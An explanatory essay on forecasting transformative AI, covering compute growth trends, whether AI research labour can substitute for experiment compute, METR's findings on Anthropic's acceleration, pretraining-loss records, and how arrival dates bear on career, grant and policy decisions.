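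Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It started from OpenAI's stock of compute in 2025, which was worth more than $15 billion and growing 2.2x a year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. The slowdown would also make compute for experiments harder to get, so it could delay some AI milestones by years.

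Companies have since expanded compute faster than the argument implies. OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling in 2026, well above the 2.2x trend. Epoch AI originally expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, but now expects the site to have more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028. Anthropic's lenders also committed money years before they could see any returns, which the argument assumes investors won't do at a large scale, although they released it in about 16 stages as the equipment arrived. The argument is stronger for a $300 billion AI chip factory, which nobody has yet tried to finance this way.

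### The 2024 estimate for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing 4x a year until 2030. It considered power, chip manufacturing, data and the "latency wall", a limit on training speed caused by unavoidable delays between successive calculations. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, which would be about as large a jump from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2. It expected power to limit growth first, followed by chip manufacturing.

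As of mid-2026, the largest known training run was still the one for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The 2024 estimate is 400 times higher. Counting from Grok 4's release, the largest runs would reach it by spring 2029 if they grew 5x a year, by late 2029 at 4x, and by early 2032 at 2.5x. Growth of 5x a year would also have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by summer 2026, but no run of that size is publicly known. A lab may have kept one secret, since Epoch AI has only limited data on closed models after early 2025. If none did, the largest runs have fallen behind the 5x trend.

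The supply of chips looks like less of an obstacle to such a run. Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 27 million H100 equivalents working at a third of their maximum speed for 8.6 months. About 16 million were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. If that stock grows 2.5x a year, the run would need about 4 percent of it at the end of 2029. If the stock grows 1.5x a year, the run would need a third of it, and no single lab is likely to use that large a share for one model.

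Power for the run also looks attainable on the current trend. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At that ratio, and with efficiency improving 40 percent a year, the run would need about 8 gigawatts in late 2029. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that the leading supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. If the power capacity of the largest single site kept doubling every ten months, it would reach 8 gigawatts in 2029. The 2024 estimate is still plausible, but only if builders keep up a pace that the energy agency doesn't expect.

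### Signs that growth has slowed

Chip sales should show a slowdown before AI models do, because labs need time to install chips and train on them. Computing power sold per quarter grew about 6x in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints that growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull while Nvidia's customers waited for its new Rubin chips. By contrast, Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If total sales still grow more slowly once Rubin chips are shipping in quantity, the lull will no longer explain the slowdown.

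Data centres are a slower but more visible sign of how fast compute is growing. Colossus 2 has 1.5 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site is larger by then, the computing power of the largest data centre will have doubled about every 11 months, instead of every seven. OpenAI's plans also suggest some slowing. It forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 by the end of the year, its power capacity will have grown 2.5x a year since 2025, down from 3x before.

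If growth in compute slows, the price of renting chips would help show why. Rents rose about 30 percent in early 2026, which suggests that supply was limiting buyers. If they keep rising during a slowdown, the likely limit is factories or power, and growth could recover as new factories and power plants open. Falling rents would suggest that customers or investors no longer want as much compute, a problem that new factories wouldn't fix.

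Compute would keep growing even if the world spent the same amount on chips every year, because each dollar would buy more compute than the year before and new chips would add to those already running. Performance per dollar has recently improved by 1.49x a year. At that rate, a training run with a fixed budget would grow by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, about a quarter of the 0.7 that leading models have averaged since 2020. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, predicts a similar slowdown, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–29. Its author calculates that an amount of scaling that took about six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years.

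## Whether algorithms can improve without more compute

Slower growth in labs' supply of chips would slow AI progress proportionally only if finding better algorithms also requires more compute. The slowdown model of Whitfill and colleagues assumes that it does. The forecasts of automated AI research in 2027 assume instead that AI researchers will improve algorithms much faster than the supply of chips grows. Both camps accept that research requires labour, whether human or AI, and compute for experiments. They disagree about how far extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute.

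### Research output from two inputs

Economists have a standard equation for producing something from two inputs, and it can express most of this disagreement:

research output = [½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ]^(1 ÷ ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1 ÷ σ

Labour includes the work of AI systems, and compute means experiment compute. Each starts at 1, so research output does too. The equal weights of one half are only for illustration. The important number is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose AI gives a lab ten times as much research labour while its experiment compute stays the same:

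| σ | Relation between labour and compute | Output with ten times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Perfect substitutes | 5.5 | Unlimited |
| 2 | Good substitutes | 4.3 | Unlimited |
| 1 | Middle case | 3.2 | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | Complements | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0 | Perfect complements | 1 | 1 |

If labour and compute are perfect substitutes, researchers can make up for missing experiments with more labour. They might predict a result well enough to skip the test, catch a bug before it wastes a week of chip time, or learn from a run a hundredth of the size. If labour and compute are perfect complements, every idea needs its own test, so extra ideas have to wait when the chips are already busy. Whenever σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits research output no matter how much labour is added.

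Forecasters often choose the middle case because it is simple. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses Ryan Greenblatt's version, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times the labour with the same compute then makes progress 3.5 times as fast. Cotra also used the middle case to calculate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working.

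AI systems that do research need compute both to run and to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats these two uses of compute as separate inputs and lists a shortage of either as a possible bottleneck. Better models can ease a shortage of compute for running AI researchers, because each chip then does more research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this effect but leaves out compute for experiments, while acknowledging that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour and hold progress back.

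### What company budgets suggest

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from data on AI companies' research compute and wages. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute should shift heavily towards compute. If it needs both together, it should keep using them in much the same proportions.

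Their baseline estimate implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes, so automated researchers could speed up progress without many more chips. Their alternative estimate, which accounts for experiments growing along with the largest models, puts the elasticity of substitution (σ) at about zero. In that case, automated researchers would achieve little without more compute.

The two estimates differ because one is based on FLOP and the other on the number of experiments a lab can run at the scale of a leading model. Suppose a lab's compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did from 2023 to 2025, while the largest training runs grow fivefold. Each year the lab has four times as much compute for experiments, but it can run 20 percent fewer at the scale of a leading model. The first measure is appropriate if small tests are enough, and the second if only tests near full scale are reliable.

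The data can't show which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had to construct their figures for research compute and wages, and they describe the result as a first estimate. Companies also chose their budgets in years when AI did little of the research. If AI systems prove much better than people at learning from small experiments, σ could rise above its historical values.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

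Some algorithmic improvements save little compute in small models but a lot in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, might be 1.1 times as efficient as the older design in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient in one of 10²⁵ FLOP.

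Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how common this is by training language models of several sizes with older and newer methods. They conclude that efficiency has improved tens of thousands of times for developers at the frontier of compute, but far less for developers of small models, roughly in line with improvements in hardware. Small tests show little benefit from a method that works well only at large scale, so researchers who can't afford large tests may overlook it. Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute could substantially slow both the discovery and the use of better algorithms.

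Their experiments were much smaller than commercial training runs, so the largest gains are extrapolations. Their results also conflict with an earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted equations to the results of existing models and found that improvements in how well methods scale had contributed very little. Gundlach and colleagues' approach seems better suited to the question, since they could change one method at a time. Still, algorithmic progress may depend less on scale than past results suggest. Labs expected to have more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that would benefit from it, and they might look for different ones if their supply were fixed.

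Davidson, who expects software-only acceleration to be possible, accepts that dependence on scale counts against it but thinks the effect is small. Whether progress takes off on fixed compute depends, in many models, on this ratio:

returns to research = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

If the ratio is above 1, each algorithmic improvement helps AI researchers enough to bring the next one sooner, but if it is below 1, progress fades. The estimated ratio is too high if part of the measured efficiency growth came from making models larger.

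Davidson illustrates the size of the error with another invented case. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3x. If it instead measured the gain by trying the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, the result might be 2.5x. The difference is modest because only a year passed between the two models. If companies measure their progress every few months, as Davidson guesses they do, compute grows little between measurements.

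Even a modest correction can matter when the ratio is near the threshold of 1, though. Growth rates are compared by their logarithms, and the logarithm of 2.5 is about a quarter less than that of 3.3. The correction would therefore lower a ratio of 1.2 to about 0.9, and progress would slow instead of accelerating.

Dependence on scale also helps explain why published rates of algorithmic progress differ so much. Epoch AI uses threefold a year. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated about sixfold, and Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold inside AI companies. In the worked example of 2020, raising the annual rate from threefold to sixfold moves the date from 2036 to about 2032. But that calculation assumes the rate doesn't depend on compute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, algorithmic progress would slow when compute stopped growing.

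### A project with a tenth of the compute

A sudden cut in compute is a useful test of theories about research because slow growth can hide how much the inputs matter. One simulation of such a cut uses the AI Futures Project's model, modified to treat AI development as one continuous training run, to compare two projects at the same level of ability. One keeps its compute fixed, and the other loses nine-tenths of it, with equal cuts to training, experiments and AI researchers. In the median case, the second project then advances about six times more slowly than the first, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to eight times.

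The answer is less than ten because progress recovers partway after the cut. At first the project adds effective compute at a tenth of the old rate. Its researchers continue to improve the algorithms, however, and each improvement makes the remaining compute go further. The slowdown eventually settles near:

slowdown = (c × 10^β)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

Here c is the factor by which research output falls, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose the cut reduces research output fourfold (c = 4) and each doubling of efficiency halves the speed of further gains (β = 1). Progress then slows by a factor of the square root of 40, or about 6.3. The factor would be four if ideas never got harder to find, since only the loss of research output would matter, and the full ten if they got harder extremely fast, because better algorithms could not make up for any of the missing compute.

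The simulation assumes that compute is this important, so its result isn't evidence that it is. Its research equation gives almost all of the weight to experiment compute, and the estimate of how strongly progress depends on that compute comes from a poll of AI researchers. The result does show that a forecaster can expect automated research to be fast and still expect a large loss of compute to slow it severely. The simulation probably underestimates the slowdown, because a real project may sometimes need to train a new model from scratch, which takes far longer with a tenth of the chips.

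### METR's evidence from Anthropic

The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic, where AI labour has grown quickly. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR measured the models' ability with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

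That interval leaves out uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's overall judgement was a doubling, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

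METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current speedup in AI development. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speedup, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

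If AI labour caused most of a doubling, labour and compute can't be strong complements. Cotra calculated that doubling overall progress through software alone requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. In the table above, however, research output can at most double when σ is 0.5, even with unlimited labour, and can't rise at all when σ is zero. The ceiling would be higher if labour had less weight initially, or if Anthropic's researchers had been short of labour rather than chips, but a σ near zero would still be very hard to defend.

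This inference fails if Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips for experiments, as Tadepalli suspects it did. METR's confidence concerns training compute, not compute for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if research compute rose in step with the help researchers got from AI, AI's own share of the acceleration would be below 50 percent. The exponents in Greenblatt's equation allow a rough version of this calculation. If the 80 percent that METR credits to AI came from labour and compute rising by the same factor, labour supplied 55 percent of that portion, or 44 percent of the total acceleration.

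Outsiders can't check which account is right because of the redactions. Anthropic explained in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that these were meant to keep useful information from competitors. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities work, before METR had reached a conclusion about it. METR described the redacted evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

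### The pretraining-loss records

OpenAI has published a different kind of measurement. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece, and its loss is the average of −log(probability given to the piece that actually came next). A lower loss means better prediction. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that progress on this task underlies most of what AI can do, and that companies should use it as a shared measure.

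overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a sample of OpenAI's own code, and GPT-4 about 0.91. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the correct continuation rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for Astra.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record of 13 models, excluding its unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once loss reaches about 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model is at 0.732, so loss would reach 0.70 in two and a half months at the new rate and in about a year and a half at the old one.

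Loss falls both when a lab trains on more compute and when it finds better methods, so the record doesn't show which caused the drop. Both may have contributed. The LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. OpenAI might have fixed its problems, applied the methods its staff had already found, and then used chips it had been unable to use well. Loss fell by an average of 0.057 a year over the four years from GPT-3.5 to Astra. If gw is right, that average is a better guide to the future than 0.156.

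Measurement problems may also account for some of the change. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI divided text into pieces differently for GPT-4o than for GPT-4, which can alter the scores, and that the sample of code is small. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, which Mowshowitz doubts but thinks possible.

Anthropic answered with its own loss record, on a scale that isn't comparable with OpenAI's. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, an average of 0.020 a year. Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, has since reached 0.237, and an unreleased November model reached 0.225. Loss fell by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the November model, roughly twice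 the earlier rate, but that compares an unreleased model with a released one.

Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes models more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4o scores 127. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason, and pretraining loss doesn't reflect that training. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either, at 0.876, but scores 137, below o1.

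This makes it less surprising that the capability indexes didn't speed up as sharply as OpenAI's loss did in 2026. As a further explanation, METR has suggested that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a better pretrained model may not immediately score higher on tests that reward long reasoning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis that has had less review than METR's usual research. Until researchers better understand how loss relates to capability, a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss can't justify changing a forecast by the same factor.

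### Smaller training runs, larger research budgets

Anthropic's December disclosures could be read as evidence that compute no longer matters much. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which presented Anthropic's loss record, attributes most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run, which finished in 2025. Kaplan thinks a developer with no limits on its research could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run.

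The claim is narrower than many readers assumed. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it doesn't leave out a much larger second stage of training. But another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" models could exclude the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable. If so, Anthropic's best models may still have needed more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

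Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need huge amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. This is consistent with his point about small runs. Suppose a lab tests a thousand ideas, each in a run 1 percent as large as its final model. If the final run takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the tests take 10²⁷, ten times as much. Someone who saw only the final run would think the lab needed little compute, even though it had used most of its compute to find out how to make that run so small. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

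So a fall in training compute per model is compatible with either view of σ. But it does affect Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, in which compute is a bottleneck because experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If leading models stay below 10²⁶ FLOP while labs keep buying chips, researchers can run more full-scale tests every year, and compute becomes less of a bottleneck. Whether this makes software-only acceleration more plausible depends on how researchers reduced training compute. If they relied on rapidly growing experiment compute, further reductions would become rarer once that growth stopped.

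### What would separate the two views

The most informative test would be to measure algorithmic progress at a company where AI labour has risen sharply while experiment compute has stayed on its old trend. Davidson proposes measuring progress at a fixed training scale, so that larger models don't inflate the gain, and has asked AI companies to publish such figures. In the middle case, ten times the labour would make research on better algorithms go about three times as fast as it otherwise would have. If σ is zero, the extra labour would make no difference. Even rough data could distinguish these outcomes, although the gap between them would narrow as researchers used up the easier ideas.

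Anthropic probably has most of the necessary numbers. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress that it could not publish, and the company knows how many chips its researchers used. A controlled trial would be more convincing, because companies tend to buy chips when research is going well. The company could randomly give some teams more AI labour, others more experiment compute and others both, then compare how much each improved the same training recipe. Whitfill and Wu hope to estimate σ from randomised trials in future work. A trial of a few months could still miss methods that help only in very large runs, so at least some teams would need enough chips to test their ideas near full scale.

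## Whether a precise date matters for decisions

Nobody has yet run the trials that could show how far AI labour can replace compute, and forecasters may still be arguing about dates when transformative AI is close. Meanwhile, students have to choose careers, foundations have to award grants and legislators have to draft laws. Most of them would probably make the same choices whether transformative AI arrives in 2050 or 2055, but many would choose differently if it were coming in 2029.

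### The case for worrying less about dates

Miles Brundage, who then worked on AI policy at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that people were putting too much effort into predicting when AGI would arrive. He thought such research had originally served to help people decide what to do and to persuade sceptics that AGI was worth discussing. Surveys, books and government reports had already largely achieved the second purpose, and someone who had ignored all of those was unlikely to be persuaded by one more careful forecast.

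Brundage thought the most useful actions were the same across any reasonable range of dates, though he accepted that AGI in one year would call for different actions from AGI in a hundred. He thought AI companies needed better ways to assess the risks of their systems, governments needed competent staff and serious regulation, and rival developers needed to talk to each other, all as quickly as possible.

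He also drew on his experience at OpenAI, where he and his colleagues had been confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images between 2020 and 2022. They were right, but this didn't help them prepare very much. They still had to study each system once it existed, because they couldn't have foreseen some of its risks.

One commenter with a similar view argued that it had been useful to learn whether the chance of AGI by 2050 was 1 percent or more than 10 percent, but that it mattered far less whether the chance was one-third or two-thirds. Either way, anyone who thinks AGI could be catastrophic has enough reason to make its safety a priority. Another reader asked whether this also applied to the difference between a 50 percent chance by 2050 and a 50 percent chance by 2027, which is a much harder case.

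Ryan Greenblatt, who publishes forecasts, has said that a median 15 years away doesn't call for very different actions from one six years away. But he thinks strategy should potentially change a lot if the chance that AI will fully automate AI research within three years rises from 20 to 50 percent.

In 2025 the leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, argued that for at least two years people had known enough to act. A plan that has to change with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. Some people had given up projects that might have been most useful in 2029, then spent months looking for quicker ones that turned out to be worse. They treated the median forecast date as a deadline, although half of the probability lies after it and an unfinished project can still do some good.

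That is a fair criticism of how people use medians. But only someone who already accepts that the danger is serious would find a pause an obvious response at any date. A legislator who thinks the danger is 30 years away can reasonably deal with other problems first.

### Decisions that do depend on the date

One reply to the PauseAI argument listed several such decisions. Campaigners need to know whether the current American administration will still be in office when the most important choices about AI come up, and whether anyone will then remember what they said in 2025. Students need to know whether they have time for graduate school, and philanthropists need to know how long to keep their money invested. Safety researchers need to know whether the first transformative models will resemble today's, since otherwise much of their work may not apply.

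An early reply to Brundage used 2030 as a dividing line. If AGI came before then, one of fewer than 15 companies would probably build it, and national governments would be too slow to have much good influence, so campaigners should concentrate on those companies and on senior researchers. If it came later, more companies and some governments would be competing and China would be more likely to lead, so it would make sense to recruit undergraduates and build up a safety community in China. These were guesses, most of them made with only 60 to 90 percent confidence. Still, they show how two campaigners with the same aim could focus on entirely different people because they expect different dates.

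The best way to spend a large budget also depends on when AI arrives. Another of Brundage's critics pointed out that if powerful AI is twice as likely to arrive within ten years, it can be worth spending twice as much on something that helps only if it arrives by then. By the same reasoning, a technology that takes 30 years to have its effect loses more than half its value if the median date for AGI is 20 years away. Brundage conceded that funding on this scale might depend on dates more than the policy work he had in mind does.

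Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modeled how fast funders should spend. They tentatively conclude that funders as a group should spend at least 5 percent of their capital each year on reducing AI risk, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimated actual spending at no more than 3 percent. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a different model, in which the recommended rate never exceeds 5 percent a year, even when AGI is assumed to arrive early. The choice of model can therefore matter as much to a funder as the choice of date.

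An extension of Cook and Corlouer's model estimates how much a better forecast would help a funder who is unsure whether the median date for transformative AI is 2027 or 2039. If the funder is nearly certain of 2039 and learns that 2027 is right, switching to the best spending plan raises the model's measure of success by about 20 percent. If the funder is nearly certain of 2027 and learns that 2039 is right, the gain is about 35 percent. But if the funder's confidence in either date changes by less than ten percentage points, changing the plan achieves almost nothing. The inputs are guesses, but the pattern fits Greenblatt's view that only large changes matter.

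Some decisions depend on when AI will transform the physical world, which comes later than the date forecasters argue about, the arrival of AGI. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI expect AGI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. Cotra asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. Someone who answers "two" and someone who answers "fifty" will disagree about how urgently to act even if they agree about 2028, so a more precise date for AGI wouldn't settle their disagreement.

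### Planning for a range of dates

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that people should hold a broad distribution over arrival dates instead of settling on an early or late one. Well-informed experts disagree, so anyone with a narrow range has to assume that many equally capable people are wrong. Most of these experts also give wide ranges themselves. The 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil had very different medians but overlapped a good deal, and Ord thinks it would be reasonable to combine the three. His own 80 percent interval runs from three to 100 years.

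He divides Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026 into American presidential terms. The forecast gave AI at the level of top experts a 28 percent chance of arriving in the current term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent in later terms. On these numbers, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a nearly two-thirds chance of being unprepared.

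Ord warns officials against using this uncertainty to pick whichever credible date suits them. He compares those who do to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because the experts also consider it credible that it won't. Officials can't wait for the uncertainty to clear up either, because by then there will probably be time only for a hasty response.

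He recommends some extra preparation for early dates, because the world would be least ready then. He thinks governments do too little of this, while people who already work on AI safety may do too much. If transformative AI comes in 2035, different companies may be leading, China may have its own advanced chip industry and voters may feel strongly about AI, so plans that depend on specific conditions in 2026 would be less useful.

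Projects that grow over many years would be worth more if transformative AI arrived later. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He once thought there was no time to write another book, since a book needs about five years to have a real effect. But he gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80 percent of its expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after they take AI into account.

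Greenblatt agrees that plans should cover a wide range of dates, but still thinks most people in the field should concentrate on early ones. His reasons are that few people are working on the problem now and that they have a good idea which companies and methods matter. He also thinks work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less often useful if AI comes early. Another forum writer thought planning for a whole distribution was too demanding for one person, who would do better to pick a year and aim to solve their part of the problem by then. These objections are compatible with much of Ord's advice, because a foundation can cover many dates by funding people who each prepare for one.

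Ord wrote before METR's report on Anthropic. A reader who now gives more weight to the next few years could still apply his method, but would get a lower value for his book.

### When an eight-year project is worth starting

Ord's calculation for the book works for any project that is worthless unless someone finishes it before transformative AI arrives. Suppose, for simplicity, that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving every year, counting from the end of 2026. The chance that it still hasn't arrived then halves with each period as long as the wait to the median date:

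chance of finishing in time = 2^(−project length ÷ years until the median date)

If the median forecast is 2050, 24 years away, an eight-year project has a 2^(−8/24), or 79 percent, chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives. The project is the better choice only if its results are worth more than 1 ÷ 0.79, or about 1.3, times those of something that produces results immediately.

| Median date | Chance that an eight-year project finishes in time | Value it needs, relative to an immediate alternative |
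|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 16% | 6.3 times |
| 2038 (Ord's median) | 63% | 1.6 times |
| 2050 | 79% | 1.3 times |
| 2055 | 83% | 1.2 times |

Hardly anyone can estimate the value of an eight-year project precisely enough to tell whether it is worth 1.2 or 1.3 times as much as the best immediate alternative. Assuming slightly slower growth in effective compute is enough to move a forecast from 2050 to 2055, but that difference should almost never decide whether to start the project. The difference between 2029 and 2050 often should, because many projects are worth 1.3 times as much as the best immediate alternative but few are worth six times as much.

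A five-year delay matters more when the expected date is near. Moving the median from 2050 to 2055 changes the probability of arrival by any particular year by at most 7 percentage points. Moving it from 2029 to 2034 changes some of those probabilities by 35 points, and the project then needs to be worth only twice as much as the alternative instead of 6.3 times. The decision depends on how long the project takes compared with the wait, and five more years change that ratio only a little when the wait is already 24 years but a lot when it is three.

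The formula undervalues long projects when the median is near, because real forecasts have long tails. Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026 had a median of 2030 but put 24 percent of the probability after January 2037. A constant yearly chance with the same median would put only about 15 percent there.

A small shift in the forecast date can also change a decision by crossing a threshold. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that would save $20 billion if transformative AI arrived within two years and would otherwise be useless. The preparations are worth buying if the chance of arrival in that time is above 5 percent. If the yearly chance is constant, that chance is 5.6 percent for a median of 2050 and 4.7 percent for 2055, so the government should buy them only in the first case. But the expected gain from buying them is only about $120 million in the first case,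 and the expected loss is about $70 million in the second, so choosing wrongly costs little when the two dates are just on either side of the threshold. With a median of 2029, the chance is 37 percent and the expected gain is more than $6 billion.

### Giving some years more weight

The project example treats every year before transformative AI as equally valuable and every year after it as worthless. In 2026, the newsletter Multiplier suggested instead estimating when the most important decisions about AI will come up, which could be before or after AI reaches a given level of ability, and then weighting each period by how much one person could influence those decisions.

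Its example is someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy. The degree would make them 40 percent more effective in each later year up to 2036 and have no effect after that. If the median date is the end of 2033 and nothing after it counts, the two options are equal, because seven years of ordinary work have the same total effect as five years at 1.4 times the effect.

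The essay then uses Greenblatt's rough estimate of when the important decisions will come up, together with guesses about how much a person's work counts in each period:

| Period | Share of important decisions | Effect of one person's work | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13 |

If only the share of decisions is counted, going straight to work scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 up to 2036, and the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With the weights in the last column, going straight to work scores 90 and the degree still scores 63.

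The result therefore depends almost entirely on the 3 in the first row. The degree is the better choice if a person's work before 2029 counts less than 1.2 times as much as work in the following years. Greenblatt's reasons for concentrating on early dates make a higher number plausible. But the essay's figures come, in its own words, from "crudely repurposing" an internal survey that asked a slightly different question. In this example, someone who spent a month improving their AGI forecast would have done better to find out whether their work really counts three times as much now.

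Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, takes the case for acting early much further. Writing a week after METR's report, he suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows AI down. He thinks most people in AI safety who don't do technical work are pursuing plans that would produce results too late. He argues that they should instead try to bring about a pause or a sharp slowdown within six to twelve months, by persuading the AI companies or lobbying the state government of California. He would turn to the federal government only after an incident about ten times as severe as any so far.

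If the median arrival date is 15 months away and the monthly chance of arrival is constant, a one-year plan has a 57 percent chance of finishing in time and a two-year plan has a 33 percent chance. The two-year plan would need to be 1.7 times as valuable to match the one-year plan, which is possible. But Jurkovic expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically during 2027, so the monthly chance would rise over the period. A pause after that speedup might also be much less useful. His deadline makes sense for people who want to prevent the speedup, but it is less convincing as advice for everyone else in the field.

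### A career, a grant, a power plant and a law

A five-year doctorate has a 31 percent chance of ending before transformative AI if the median arrival date is 2029, 87 percent if it is 2050 and 89 percent if it is 2055. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic, discussed a case like the 2029 one with young researchers at Stanford in June 2026. According to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), he warned that if AGI arrives within three years, the usual path from doctorate to tenure will no longer be the safe choice. He said a single prompt to a new model might quickly surpass two years of a researcher's work, and he advised choosing problems where researchers benefit as AI improves.

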